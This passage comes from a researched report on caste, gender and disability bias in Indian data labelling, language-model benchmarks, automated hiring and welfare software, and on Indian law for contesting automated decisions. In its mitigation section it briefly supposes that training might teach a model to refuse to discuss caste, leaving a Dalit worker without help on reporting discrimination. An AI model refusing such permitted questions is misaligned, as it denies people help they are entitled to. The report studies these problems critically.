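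With the right to reasons, an Urban Company beautician in Bangalore could learn that the company had blocked her for a rating of 4.68 and which jobs had lowered it. She still could not tell whether customers had marked her down because of her surname, and neither could the company without a test like the one above. The notice rule may also not cover a lockout of a day or two, since the contract continues while the worker earns nothing.

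### The women who label data for AI

Workers also rate material for the companies that build AI systems. To train software that recognises abusive content, a company needs many examples that people have already sorted. A worker looks at each image, video or message and chooses a category. In India, outsourcing firms have hired many women for this work, and some of them spend their days looking at violence and sexual abuse. Some of the women hired live in small towns and villages, where a job on a laptop or phone can be better paid and more acceptable to the family than the alternatives.

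The firms monitor these workers as closely as the platforms monitor their drivers. A common method is to mix in items whose answers the firm already knows and use them to calculate each worker's accuracy. Another is to give the same item to several people and take the majority's answer. Both methods work well for deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but they are less reliable for judging an insult whose meaning depends on caste.

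Suppose three people judge whether a message is casteist, and one in six of the available workers is Dalit. If the company assigns them at random, Dalits will be a majority of the three only about 7% of the time. If the other two miss an insult that a Dalit worker recognises, the message goes into the training data as harmless. Her accuracy score also falls because she disagreed with them.

This example shows a risk, but how often it happens is unknown. Companies rarely disclose who labels their data, and there appears to be no public breakdown of the workforce by caste. They also do not usually publish how often workers disagreed, though they need that information to calculate the scores. Releasing the individual judgements, along with the caste of workers who choose to disclose it, would show whether Dalit labellers see abuse that their colleagues miss.

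## Language models: stereotypes and judgements about people

Data labellers' choices help to train language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns which words tend to follow which by training on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. If that text often links Brahmins with scholarship and Dalits with dirt, the model can learn those links. People use these models to write stories, give advice and sort job applications, so a stereotype in the training text can affect who gets an interview.

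Researchers test for caste stereotypes in several ways, and many studies combine them:

- Paired sentences differ in a single word, such as "Brahmin" or "Dalit", and the tester checks which version the model prefers.
- Ambiguous questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to decide.
- Open-ended tests ask for stories or lists of names, and the tester counts which groups appear.
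- Embedding tests turn words or sentences into lists of numbers and measure how close those for one group lie to words such as "rich" or "dirty".
- Indirect cues replace a stated caste with a surname, a food, a religious object or a family occupation.

Indirect cues matter because companies train their models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, and that training may work only when the question names a group.

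### One question and its score

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) used ambiguous questions to compare how models respond to stated identities and to indirect cues. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, declined to answer when the question mentioned a Muslim or a man called Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when it described a person who prays five times a day. The researchers took 140 possible cues from a database of common-sense associations, asked 110 people which group each one suggested, and kept the 60 on which people largely agreed.

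An invented question in the same format shows how the scoring works. Person A comes from a family of priests, Person B is an outcast, and both were in the office when some money went missing. The question is who took it. There is no evidence in the text either way, so the right answer is "unknown". Naming Person B fits the stereotype, and naming Person A goes against it. In a companion question about who reported the loss, the stereotyped answer is Person A.

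Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 30 of 100 such questions and names someone in the other 70, and 56 of those 70 answers fit the stereotype. The score for the answers that name someone is 2 × 56/70 − 1 = 0.6. Multiplying this by 0.7, the share of questions on which the model named someone, gives a final score of 0.42. Subtracting the 14 answers that go against the stereotype from the 56 that fit it, and dividing by 100, gives the same result. A model scores 0 if it always answers "unknown" or guesses evenly, and 1 if it always follows the stereotype.

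The study tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three closed ones, which are available only through the companies that own them. With indirect cues, the open-weight models averaged 0.60 on caste, compared with 0.43 on wealth, 0.30 on age, 0.15 on region and 0.11 on religion. Several scored close to zero on gender, but three scored above 0.3. The closed models did better on caste, with 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To save money, the researchers gave the closed models only 600 questions across all six categories, so these two figures are based on a few dozen questions each.

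The caste result has a more serious weakness, because the only cue for Dalits that passed the check with human readers was "is outcast". In ordinary English, an outcast is anyone whom other people have rejected, so a model that blames the outcast for a theft may be reacting to that meaning rather than to caste. On control questions where the people differed only in which pens or folders they owned, the open-weight models were right at least 93% of the time. This rules out the question format as the cause, but the word "outcast" could still be responsible.

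The scores for questions that stated a caste directly don't have this problem, and some were high. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 and two open-weight models from OpenAI scored about 0.4, while the average across all categories was 0.05. So some models follow caste stereotypes. It is uncertain how much more they do so when the caste is only implied. A cue such as a father's work as a leather tanner would be a better test.

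### Who appears in stories and lists of names

Open-ended tests come closer to everyday use. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,200 stories that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half the requests asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers looked up each caste in government lists and compared the results with the state's population.

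When each request was made on its own, the stories overrepresented the general category. Its share of birth stories exceeded its share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In stories about deaths, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. The exact gaps deserve some caution because the study took its population shares from the 2011 census, which did not count OBCs. The split between OBC and general is therefore much less certain than the SC and ST shares.

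The researchers also showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This changed the mix of castes but did not always make it more accurate. In Rajasthan, asking for a different birth story brought all four categories close to their real shares. In Uttar Pradesh, the general category was still 43 points too high. In Odisha, asking for another birth story pushed the general category below its real share.

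Some of the added variety was false. GPT-4 Turbo invented caste names, most often for Odisha (18.2%, compared with 2.4% for Uttar Pradesh), and its stories about Adivasis tended to say "tribal" without naming a tribe. The wedding stories also contained far more marriages between caste categories than occur in India. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model picks the bride's and groom's castes separately. If three categories made up 40%, 40% and 20% of a population and people married without regard to caste, 64% of couples would be mixed (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8). The same calculation for each state gives a figure close to the rate in the stories. These weddings hide how strongly caste still governs who marries whom, though a reader might find them progressive.

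The study's boldest argument is that the model exaggerates majorities, so a group that appears only somewhat more often than others in the training text dominates the output almost completely. Muslims, for instance, almost never appeared in the stories, although much online text is about Indian Muslims. If this is right, adding more Dalit writing to the training text would help less than hoped. But the researchers had no access to that text, so they could not measure how much of the imbalance the model had added.

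Lists of names show a similar pattern. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 50 names of people in each of 128 kinds of job. Scheduled Caste surnames made up at most 4% of the names in any of the nine broad classes of work, and Scheduled Tribe surnames at most 1%. The paper puts their real shares of the workforce at 17.9% and 15.8%, though the second figure looks too high, since Scheduled Tribes were 8.6% of the population in 2011.

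The gap is probably smaller than it appears, because the researchers used Outkast and gave each surname its most common category, which counts every Dalit called Kumar as "other". A fairer comparison would run the names of real workers through the same program, which would undercount SC members there too. That undercount is unlikely to bring 17.9% down to 4%, however.

Asking for names from a particular district raised the share of Scheduled Caste (SC) names to 10.3% for GPT-3.5 and 12.6% for GPT-4. But the models gave much the same caste mix for every district, while the actual mix varies widely across India's 641 districts. Asking for names from all caste categories produced more SC and Scheduled Tribe (ST) names, especially for jobs that need little schooling.

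### Crime, work and wealth

A model can mention Dalits often and still portray them badly. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested how models portray social groups, using 20,000 short scenarios, each with a gap for a group's name. The groups were 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional identities and 19 tribes. One task gave the model two versions of the same event, such as a man caught picking a pocket, and asked which was more plausible. Another described two people involved in a dispute or considered for a prize, and asked who was responsible or who deserved the prize. A third asked for advice or a report, which another model then judged.

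The researchers treated each choice as a match between two groups and ranked the groups by how often they won, once for good events and once for bad ones. A group's score is its rank for bad events minus its rank for good ones. For example, a caste that ranks 20th of 24 for good events and 3rd for bad ones scores 3 − 20 = −17, which means that the model links it more with bad events than with good ones. Dalits and Chamars (a Dalit caste) had negative average scores across 14 models, while Brahmins had a positive average.

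The difference was largest for subjects such as crime and leadership. In scenarios about crime, models picked the version with a Dalit in nearly 70% of comparisons and the version with a Brahmin in under 35%. A separate measure was how often the models matched a group with its own stereotype. For stereotypes about work, they did so nearly 72% of the time for Dalits and 40% for Brahmins, compared with 33% for random answers.

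These averages hide large differences between models in how often they refused to choose, the response the researchers wanted. In the plausibility task, GPT-4o refused 90% of the bad scenarios about caste, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 8%. Adding a "none of the above" option made refusals more common, so part of the measured bias came from a question that pressed the model to pick someone.

Surnames produce similar results even when the prompt doesn't mention caste. Zaveri and Shah asked language models for the background, job and income of 300 invented people, combining 150 surnames with the first names Aman and Sapna. GPT-3.5 gave 98% of people with Scheduled Tribe (ST) surnames jobs in the two lowest educational bands, and gave none of them more than ₹50,000 a month. It gave 74% of people with "other" surnames jobs that need more than 13 years of schooling. GPT-4 showed the same tendency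 less strongly. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that, across thousands of prompts, models made people called Sharma, Iyer, Mehta or Patel engineers and professors. They associated Dalit names with dirt and danger, or occasionally with stories of overcoming hardship.

Some of these links reflect real inequality. SC and ST workers earn less on average, and a model that has learned this can give useful answers about labour policy. It causes harm when it applies the average to an individual based only on a surname.

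*IndiCASA* (Santhosh, Akshay Govind and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to gender and disability. The researchers gave a model a sentence with a gap, such as one about a family in a luxurious mansion, and let it fill the gap freely. A second program then judged whether the finished sentence was closer to a known stereotype or to its opposite. Standard embedding software does this badly because it treats "the Dalit family lived in a mansion" and "the Brahmin family lived in a mansion" as nearly identical. The researchers therefore trained their program, using 2,575 sentences checked by language experts and social scientists, to treat sentences of the same kind as more similar and stereotypes and their opposites as less similar.

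Scores range from 0, for a model that completes half of its sentences with stereotypes, to 100, for a model that always or never does so. The table gives the scores for six of the seven models.

| Model | Caste | Gender | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3 | 3.4 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.2 | 10.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 32.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 17.4 | 3.8 | 27.3 |
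| Phi-3.5 mini | 24.4 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 8B | 25.0 | 20.4 | 41.7 |

The paper concludes that disability bias is especially persistent, and five of the seven models had their highest score in that category. But almost all the disability scores are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each model completed only about 24 sentences about disability. One sentence more or less would then move a score by 8 points. Some figures in the paper's text also differ from its table, such as Llama 3.1 8B's disability score, which is 34.0 in the text but 25.0 in the table. The results are a reason to test disability bias with far more sentences, but they are not reliable enough to rank these models.

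### Hindi text and pictures

Those studies were mainly in English. IndiBias, the older collection from which Santhosh and colleagues took their test sentences, has 800 sentence pairs in both English and Hindi. Most pairs differ only in a label such as "higher caste", so they reveal little about subtler cues in either language.

*BhashaKritika* (2025) looks at an earlier stage, the text from which models learn. Indian languages have much less online text than English, so developers use existing models to write more of it. The project checked its artificial Hindi text with the Word Embedding Association Test, which uses two lists of group words and two lists of descriptive words. Each word becomes a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two of these lists measures how alike the words are. For a group word w, the test calculates

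s(w) = average similarity to the first descriptive list − average similarity to the second.

It then subtracts one group's average s from the other's and divides the difference by the standard deviation across all the group words. Suppose words for dominant castes average 0.10 on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, words for marginalised castes average −0.10, and the standard deviation is 0.125. The effect size is then 1.6, close to the maximum of 2.

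The researchers chose the Hindi words by hand and compared several styles of writing, including textbooks and blog posts. A check at this stage could stop one model's stereotypes from passing into the next. But the check depends heavily on the word lists, and a list of Hindi caste terms doesn't cover Tamil or Odia.

Ghosh's 2024 study, *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, examined caste in image generators. Pictures are harder to score than sentences. A tester can count surnames in a list automatically, but someone has to judge whether a picture of "a Dalit family" shows poverty, and whether the skin is darker than in a picture of "an Indian family". With video, they also have to judge what people do and how others treat them. A fair test would need many images for each request and judges who have not seen the request.

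### Shortlisting job applicants

Zaveri and Shah tested whether such associations affect decisions by asking ChatGPT to choose three of 12 résumés for an engineering job. Four applicants had SC surnames, four had ST surnames and four had other surnames. The researchers matched names to résumés at random and repeated the exercise 1,000 times with new combinations, so that differences in qualifications would even out. An unbiased model would give each name a 25% chance of being chosen.

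The paper reports that ChatGPT chose applicants from marginalised castes only 16% of the time. If SC and ST applicants together got 16% of the places, each of them had about a 6% chance of being chosen, and each of the other applicants had a 63% chance. If each of the two groups got 16%, the chances were 12% and 51%, which is still a very large gap.

Human recruiters discriminated much less in Thorat and Attewell's field experiment, where a Dalit surname cut the odds of a positive reply by about a third. The two tests are not directly comparable, because a recruiter can call back everyone who looks suitable, while the model had to reject nine of twelve. The gap therefore doesn't show that a model is many times more prejudiced than a person.

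Limiting the choice to three places makes small preferences look big. Suppose a model scores each résumé out of 100 and takes off one point for a Dalit surname. If the applicants are otherwise equal, people from other castes will get all three places every time. A recruiter with the same slight prejudice and no limit on callbacks might call nearly everyone. The instructions in ChatGPT's test also described the job only as having "open ended requirements", so there was little to base the choice on besides the résumés' general quality and the names.

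The ST result may partly reflect regional bias. Some ST surnames, such as Boro, belong to communities in the north-east, and Nawale and colleagues found that models also portray north-easterners negatively. Using surnames from different castes within one state would separate the two effects. Lenders could check their own models similarly, by submitting identical loan applications under different surnames and comparing both interest rates and refusals.

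The experiment is the strongest evidence here that a surname alone can affect a model's decision, although it tested two old models, and an employer with a detailed job description might get a smaller gap.

### Disability, gender and caste together

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studies the language of hiring discussions written by models. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, to write a conversation between two managers about a candidate for a teaching or software job. The candidates had the same age and experience and a gender-neutral name. The researchers varied whether the candidate was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, along with the candidate's gender, nationality and caste, which produced 47 profiles and 2,820 conversations.

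The team looked for eight kinds of harmful language. Some treat disabled people as helpless or assume they all have the same needs. Others praise a candidate as an inspiration or credit them with special powers. Another kind, tokenism, values someone mainly for what they add to an organisation's diversity. Three of the researchers labelled sample conversations. Their agreement was poor at first (0.37, where 1 is perfect) but rose to 0.71 after they discussed their differences. GPT-5 then labelled most of the conversations.

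Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one of the eight. The models produced lines questioning how a blind teacher would control a class and suggesting that an autistic programmer might write "bug-free code". Talk of inspiration, special powers and diversity became 10–51% more common when the disabled candidate was also Dalit, a woman or transgender, but only 6% more common when the candidate was also a man or a Brahmin. In one conversation, the open model OLMo 2 wrote that a candidate's blindness and identity as a Dalit woman might cause "major challenges".

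The 99.7% figure needs careful reading because some of the paper's labels for harmful language evidently apply to ordinary hiring talk. One of its examples is a manager's remark that disabled people can be just as productive "with the right tools". This can be condescending, but Indian law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, which they can't do without discussing tools. The labels also appeared in 43.3% of conversations about a candidate with no stated disability, gender or caste.

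The comparison between Dalit and Brahmin candidates is more convincing, because candidates in both groups were disabled and the conversations had the same form. However, the study reports the wording of the conversations but not the share of candidates hired, so it does not show who got the job. A manager in one of these conversations might recommend a Dalit woman for the wrong reasons, or reject her politely. The prompts also stated each identity outright, whereas a real applicant might not mention any of them.

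Widely used filters for offensive text, including those from OpenAI and Microsoft, flagged nothing in the conversations. These filters are designed to detect abuse, and the managers were courteous. An employer relying on such a filter would get no warning. None of the six models was Indian, and Phutane and colleagues suggest testing models built for Indian languages with the same method.

### Would removing surnames help?

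One remedy for surname bias is to delete the surname before the model reads the application, but the essay in The India Forum argued that the rest of the application would still reveal the applicant's caste.

Suppose 200 Dalits and 800 other people apply for a job. Sixty percent of the Dalits and 20% of the others went to a rural college, and the rest went to a well-known city college. The software isn't given their names. It shortlists 10% of the applicants from the rural college and 30% of those from the city college.

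| | Rural college | City college | Shortlisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit applicants | 120 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36 | 18% |
| Other applicants | 160 | 640 | 16 + 192 = 208 | 26% |

Dalits would be about 0.7 times as likely as Brahmins to make the shortlist, even though the software treats a Dalit and a Brahmin from the same college identically. Whether this is unfair depends on whether city graduates do the job better. If they do, the employer has some reason to prefer them. If they do it equally well, the software favours applicants whose families could afford to send them to the city.

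Zaveri and Shah's experiment directly supports the first step of the objection, that a surname can affect a shortlist. They assigned surnames at random, so the rest of the résumé carried no information about caste, and deleting the surnames would have closed the whole gap. In real applications, other details can also indicate caste, so deleting surnames would close only the part of the gap that comes from the name itself.

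The rest of the objection is an inference, though a reasonable one. Castes differ in schooling and in where they live, so a college or an address must carry some information about caste. This does not show that current models use that information when they rank Indian applicants. Vedula and colleagues showed that models can react to indirect signs of identity, but signs such as a sacred thread or a habit of reciting mantras do not appear on a résumé.

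Researchers could test how accurately a program predicts caste from job applications without names, using real applications from volunteers who state their caste. They could also change one detail at a time, such as the address, and see whether the applicant's ranking changes. Employers can already remove a father's occupation or a home address, since neither helps to judge an engineer. College and work history are harder to remove because they also describe what the applicant can do.

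### Do the test scores predict harm?

None of these studies followed a real applicant through a real company's software, so they did not test whether benchmark scores predict harm in use. The link may be weak, because two of the benchmarks gave conflicting results on which bias is worse in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Vedula and colleagues found that caste was its worst category with indirect cues, while Santhosh and colleagues gave it a bias score twice as high for gender as for caste. Given this conflict, neither result is much help in predicting how the model would treat a Dalit woman who applies for a loan.

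The models also showed less caste bias when they had more information. In *ImplicitBBQ*, their bias scores for caste fell to between 0.03 and 0.14 when the text made clear who had done what. Much office work resembles those clearer questions, but shortlisting similar applicants for a popular job is closer to the ambiguous ones, because small differences between good résumés leave room for stereotypes to influence the choice. Low scores on clear questions are therefore weak evidence that a model would treat those applicants fairly.

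The evidence on newer models is encouraging but incomplete. GPT-4 gave less stereotyped jobs and incomes than GPT-3.5, and the closed models in the 2026 study scored far lower on caste than the open-weight ones. Size alone does not explain this, since Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger open-weight models, had the highest caste score, 0.71. The GPT-4 Turbo stories, GPT-3.5 shortlists and Gemini 1.5 choices come from models that their makers have since replaced, so they don't reliably describe current products. It is unclear whether the newest models have the same problem, because nobody has repeated the résumé and story tests on them in the same form.

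A company's software can also keep using an old model long after a better one appears. The most informative test would be to run matched applications through that software, using the employer's own instructions, and to repeat this after every update.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

Changing the instructions is the easiest remedy. Vedula and colleagues told the models to avoid stereotypes and to answer "unknown" when the text was unclear. For the open-weight models, this cut the average score across all categories from 0.31 to 0.13 when the cues were indirect. Asking the models to reason step by step had about the same effect, and adding five worked examples to the fairness instruction cut the score to 0.06.

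Caste bias was harder to reduce. The table gives the scores on caste alone. The step-by-step average for the open-weight models was calculated from their eight separate results.

| Instructions | Open-weight average | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Reason step by step | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
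| Fairness instruction and five examples | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

According to the paper, the remaining caste score of 0.23 is more than four times that of any other category. But its detailed results put age at about 0.09, so caste is still clearly the worst category, with a score less than three times that of age.

A bias score near zero can also hide bad answers. When reasoning step by step, Claude 4.5 Haiku still named someone in 71% of the ambiguous caste questions. Its guesses split almost evenly between the stereotype and its opposite, so they cancelled out in the score. This is better than always blaming the Dalit, but the model would still blame innocent people.

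The worked examples taught the models to say "unknown", and a recruiter who wants three names can't use that answer. Zaveri and Shah tried examples closer to the task of shortlisting. Before asking ChatGPT for a shortlist, they showed it three résumés of people the firm had supposedly hired, one from each caste category, and told it to use them as a guide. They found that this reduced the bias. A firm that has hired only Brahmins could not honestly give such examples, and showing the model the firm's real hiring record might increase the bias.

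Phutane and colleagues trained a small model to find harmful language that ordinary filters miss. On conversations not used in training, its F1 score against human labels ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, depending on the kind of harmful language. Such a detector could alert an employer to harmful language in the reasons a model gives, but it would not detect a model that ranked Dalit applicants lower without giving reasons.

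Other methods change how a model chooses its words. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Decoding is the process of choosing among them. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, proposes a decoding method that uses additional knowledge to keep the output in line with constitutional values. For example, if "Dalit" is a likely next word in a sentence about a theft, a method of this kind can make another continuation more likely before the word appears.

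Changing the decoding avoids having to retrain a model, and the same layer can work with several models. But whoever applies it needs control over how the model generates text, which companies that sell access to closed models often do not give. The extra checking also takes time and computing power. And because the layer acts on the words, it may make a model's explanation sound fairer without changing the score that put an applicant at the bottom of the list.

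Vedula and colleagues suspect that correcting caste bias may require changes during training instead. They see signs of how deep the associations go in the stories that Seth and colleagues collected and in *DECASTE*, a 2025 analysis of caste stereotypes by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues. Training could also go wrong, for instance by teaching a model to refuse to discuss caste. Such a model would do well on most of these benchmarks, but it would be useless to a Dalit worker who asks how to report discrimination.

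## What Indian law requires and how people can contest a decision

How someone can contest a decision depends mainly on who made it. The constitution gives people enforceable rights against government offices, but fewer and less certain rights against private companies. No Indian statute deals generally with automated decisions, so people contesting one have to rely on older rules about fair procedure, equality and access to information.

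### From a refusal to a court

Indian courts have long held that an office should normally notify and hear a person before taking away something she already receives. Haryana's pension procedure nevertheless listed no text message for a stopped payment. A widow whose pension stops because a state database overstates her income may therefore learn of the decision only when the money fails to arrive. Telangana also rejected ration-card applications without notice. A first-time applicant has a weaker claim to a hearing, because the office is not taking anything from her.

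The Right to Information Act requires public offices to give people reasons for administrative decisions that affect them. "Income above the limit" is a reason, but the widow can't tell from it which record to challenge, and no general rule makes the office name the database or the matched record. She can ask for both in an RTI request, which costs ₹10 at central government offices and is free for people below the poverty line. But people often prove poverty with the kind of ration card that software may have cancelled. The office has 30 days to reply. If it refuses, she can appeal to a senior officer and then to an information commission, where a case can take more than a year.

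Indian law gives people no general right to have a human review an automated decision. The Supreme Court's disability ruling ordered human review of rejected digital identity checks, but a pensioner whose income is recorded incorrectly has to find an official willing to override the database entry, and in Telangana many officials relied on the database instead.

Options for appeal vary by programme and institution. A family that loses its ration card can complain to the district grievance officer or state food commission provided for by the National Food Security Act of 2013. The national pension programme is based on guidelines rather than an act and has no equivalent system. A customer rejected by a bank's app can complain to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman free of charge. An applicant rejected by a private employer's software usually has no one to appeal to, and may not know that the employer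 used software.

The last step is to petition the state's High Court or the Supreme Court, either of which can order an office to restore a benefit. A 1987 law entitles women, SC and ST members and disabled people to a free lawyer whatever their income, while most other people qualify only if their income is low. But a free lawyer doesn't replace lost wages. A worker who misses a day on the rural employment programme loses ₹283 on average, more than a third of a ₹750 monthly pension like the one Sangri Devi lost in Rajasthan. Activists can petition for people who can't afford to, as S.Q. Masood did over Telangana's ration cards, but someone first has to notice that many families have the same problem.

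### Equality rights and private companies

Article 14 of the constitution guarantees equality before the law. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate on grounds including caste, religion and sex, and Article 16 does the same for government jobs. Neither article lists disability as a ground. Most of these rights bind only the state. The Centre for Law and Policy Research's *The Rehashing of Horizontal rights discourse* lists four articles that expressly bind private parties too, including Article 17, which abolishes untouchability.

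A 1955 law makes it a crime to refuse someone services or keep them out of a job on the ground of untouchability. If the victim belongs to a Scheduled Caste, the court presumes that untouchability was the reason unless the accused proves otherwise. This presumption would help a Dalit man turned away by a shopkeeper more than one challenging a lender's software, because the borrower would first have to show that the lender refused him terms it gave to similar applicants, and only the lender has those records.

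Article 15 also bars private parties from discriminating in access to "shops". *Horizontal Discrimination and Article 15(2) of the Indian Constitution* (Bhatia, 2016) argues for reading that word in light of its history. The Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in 2011, in a case about a private medical college. On a broad reading, a bank that offers accounts through an app is a shop. It is harder to count an employer choosing staff as one, because the employer is buying labour rather than offering a service.

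In *Kaushal Kishor*, decided in January 2023, four of five Supreme Court judges held that people can enforce Articles 19 and 21 against private parties. Article 19 protects freedoms such as speech, and Article 21 protects life and liberty. Vardarajan (2023) points out that the ruling covers only those two articles and leaves several questions about private liability unanswered. Article 21 now includes digital access but not the general guarantee of equality. A blind customer may therefore have a stronger constitutional claim against a private bank than a Dalit applicant has against a private employer.

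*'The Private is Political'* (Bhatnagar, 2025) describes a wider test, proposed by Bhatia, that would apply constitutional rights between private parties when an institution is pervasive and hard to leave, and creates an imbalance of power that lets one party violate the other's rights. A platform that controls a beautician's bookings and rating history might well meet this test, but the courts have not adopted it as a general rule.

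In the most useful recent precedent, the Supreme Court in October 2025 ordered a private school to compensate Jane Kaushik, a teacher whose job offer it had withdrawn after her identity documents showed that she was transgender. According to Law and Other Things' *Equity and Dignity at Work*, the court held that a 2019 law on transgender rights had made the rights to equality, dignity and non-discrimination enforceable against private establishments, and that these establishments must make reasonable adjustments for transgender people. In the judgment, reproduced by Supreme Court Cases, the judges said that failing to act can itself be discrimination where there is a duty to act.

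That reasoning could apply to software. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Transgender Rights in Employment After Jane Kaushik v Union of India* reports that some documentation portals do not accept transgender as a category. An employer that relied on such a portal and offered no other way to apply could be discriminating by omission.

But the ruling depends on the 2019 law, and no similar civil law protects Dalits against discrimination by private employers. The compensation remedy is also narrow. The violation must be gross and obvious, and it must either affect many people or have a victim so poor, disabled or disadvantaged that sending them to an ordinary civil court would be unjust. A school that withdraws an offer after seeing someone's documents can meet that standard, but a program that ranks a Dalit applicant fortieth instead of tenth probably cannot, because the ranking doesn't look unlawful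 until someone compares it with others. The Law and Other Things article suggests that the remedy may be more theoretical than practical even for ordinary labour disputes.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Most of the harms caused by software are what lawyers call indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule, such as a fingerprint check, puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The Supreme Court formally recognised the idea in *Nitisha* (2021), a case brought by women army officers. The army had judged them for permanent posts by fitness standards that men had met at a younger age. Under the two-part Canadian test that the court adopted, judges examine whether a rule affects one group disproportionately and whether it reinforces or worsens that group's disadvantage, and claimants do not have to prove an intent to discriminate.

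In *Shreya Kumari Tirkey versus The State of Jharkhand & Ors* (2025), the Supreme Court of India extended the principle to caste, religion, race and several other grounds. Tirkey, a Scheduled Tribe candidate for the state civil service, had passed two written stages and attended her interview. The recruiters' notice set the medical examination for the "next day", which she took to mean the day after all the interviews ended. She arrived a day late and lost her place. The judges said a policy that looks neutral may burden historically marginalised castes the most, and that the state has a constitutional duty to prevent this. They ordered a new medical examination and, if she passed, an extra post for her.

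The principle is broad, but the case gives little guidance on proving it. The order cites no figures comparing how many Scheduled Tribe and other candidates missed the examination, and an ambiguous notice could mislead anyone. The judges relied heavily on the notice's wording and the lack of any way to seek redress, and called their order a "one-time relaxation". Tirkey also waited more than three years for the order.

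Courts have applied the *Nitisha* test inconsistently. At a discussion reported in the Centre for Law and Policy Research's *Indirect Discrimination After Nitisha* (2025), the law professor Jai Brunner said some High Courts had referred to indirect discrimination without applying the test. The Supreme Court has said evidence of indirect discrimination need not be purely statistical, but it remains unclear what evidence is enough.

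A challenge to Jharkhand's cancellation of unlinked ration cards would have a good start in the survey finding that the affected households tended to be of lower caste. Losing food would clearly worsen their disadvantage. The state could reply that poverty and poor schooling explained the pattern. That reply should not defeat the claim, because the test concerns a rule's effects on a group that is already disadvantaged. But Article 15 forbids discrimination "only" on the listed grounds, and a cautious judge might still want evidence that caste mattered separately from poverty and schooling.

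Disabled people have a stronger legal basis for contesting a decision, because the 2016 disability act defines discrimination to include a rule's effects as well as its purpose. In a case about a government employee with a mental disability, the Supreme Court held that disciplinary proceedings against people with such disabilities can be indirect discrimination. Bar and Bench's *Initiation of disciplinary proceedings against persons with mental disabilities* reported that disability needs to be only one of the factors behind the treatment. This matters for software because a failed scan may have several causes. In a March 2025 judgment about visually impaired candidates for judgeships, the Supreme Court of India (2025) argued that the right against disability discrimination should be treated as a fundamental right.

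Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Missed Opportunity for the Supreme Court of India* discusses a candidate with a learning disability who scored 50% in an admission test. The court held her to the general 64% cut-off, although other disabled candidates needed only 32%. The article argues that the judges should have examined how the higher cut-off affected people with learning disabilities. Hiring software that uses a fixed cut-off could exclude them in the same way.

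### Data protection and the right to information

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is India's first general privacy law. The government issued rules under the Act in November 2025 and set most of its duties to begin in May 2027, so people who are refused a benefit today cannot yet use most of its protections.

The most promising provision for the widow with the wrong income entry requires an organisation to keep her data complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use that data to make a decision about her. But the act lets the state process people's data for benefits without fresh consent, and its rights to see and correct data were drafted for data that people consented to share. A pensioner whose income figure came from another government database may therefore struggle to use those rights.

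The act also doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation or human review of an automated decision. A person must first complain to the organisation, which can take up to 90 days to respond, and then to a new Data Protection Board. The board can fine organisations up to ₹2.5 billion, but the money goes to the government, not the victim. It can also fine an individual up to ₹10,000 for a false or frivolous complaint, which might deter a poor person who is unsure what went wrong.

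The central government can exempt any state agency from the whole act on grounds such as security or public order. Most of the act's duties and individual rights also do not apply to data used to prevent, detect or investigate crime, so someone on a police watch list gains little from it. Another exemption could help auditors. It covers research and statistics, as long as the data is not used to make decisions about particular people.

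The act has already changed the Right to Information Act. Officials could previously withhold personal information in some circumstances but had to release it if the larger public interest justified disclosure. The amendment removed those conditions, including the public-interest clause. Supporters of the change can cite a separate section of the information law, under which an office "may" still release exempt material when the public interest outweighs the harm. Release under that section is optional, however, and the office makes the first decision.

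The change affects checks on individual cases more than it affects statistics. The number of Dalit women whose pensions stopped in a district is not personal information, so an office that has the figure can still publish it. Campaigners need lists of people recorded as dead to find those who are alive, but such lists are personal information. The food security law requires states to keep ration records open for public inspection, which should protect some of this work.

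Several petitions before the Supreme Court challenge the amendment. At a hearing in August 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi said the question was whether the law could ban all disclosure or had to take a "proportionate approach", Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* In October, the court asked the government to respond to a request to suspend the challenged provisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the judges had listed the cases for 17 November.

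### Source code and trade secrets

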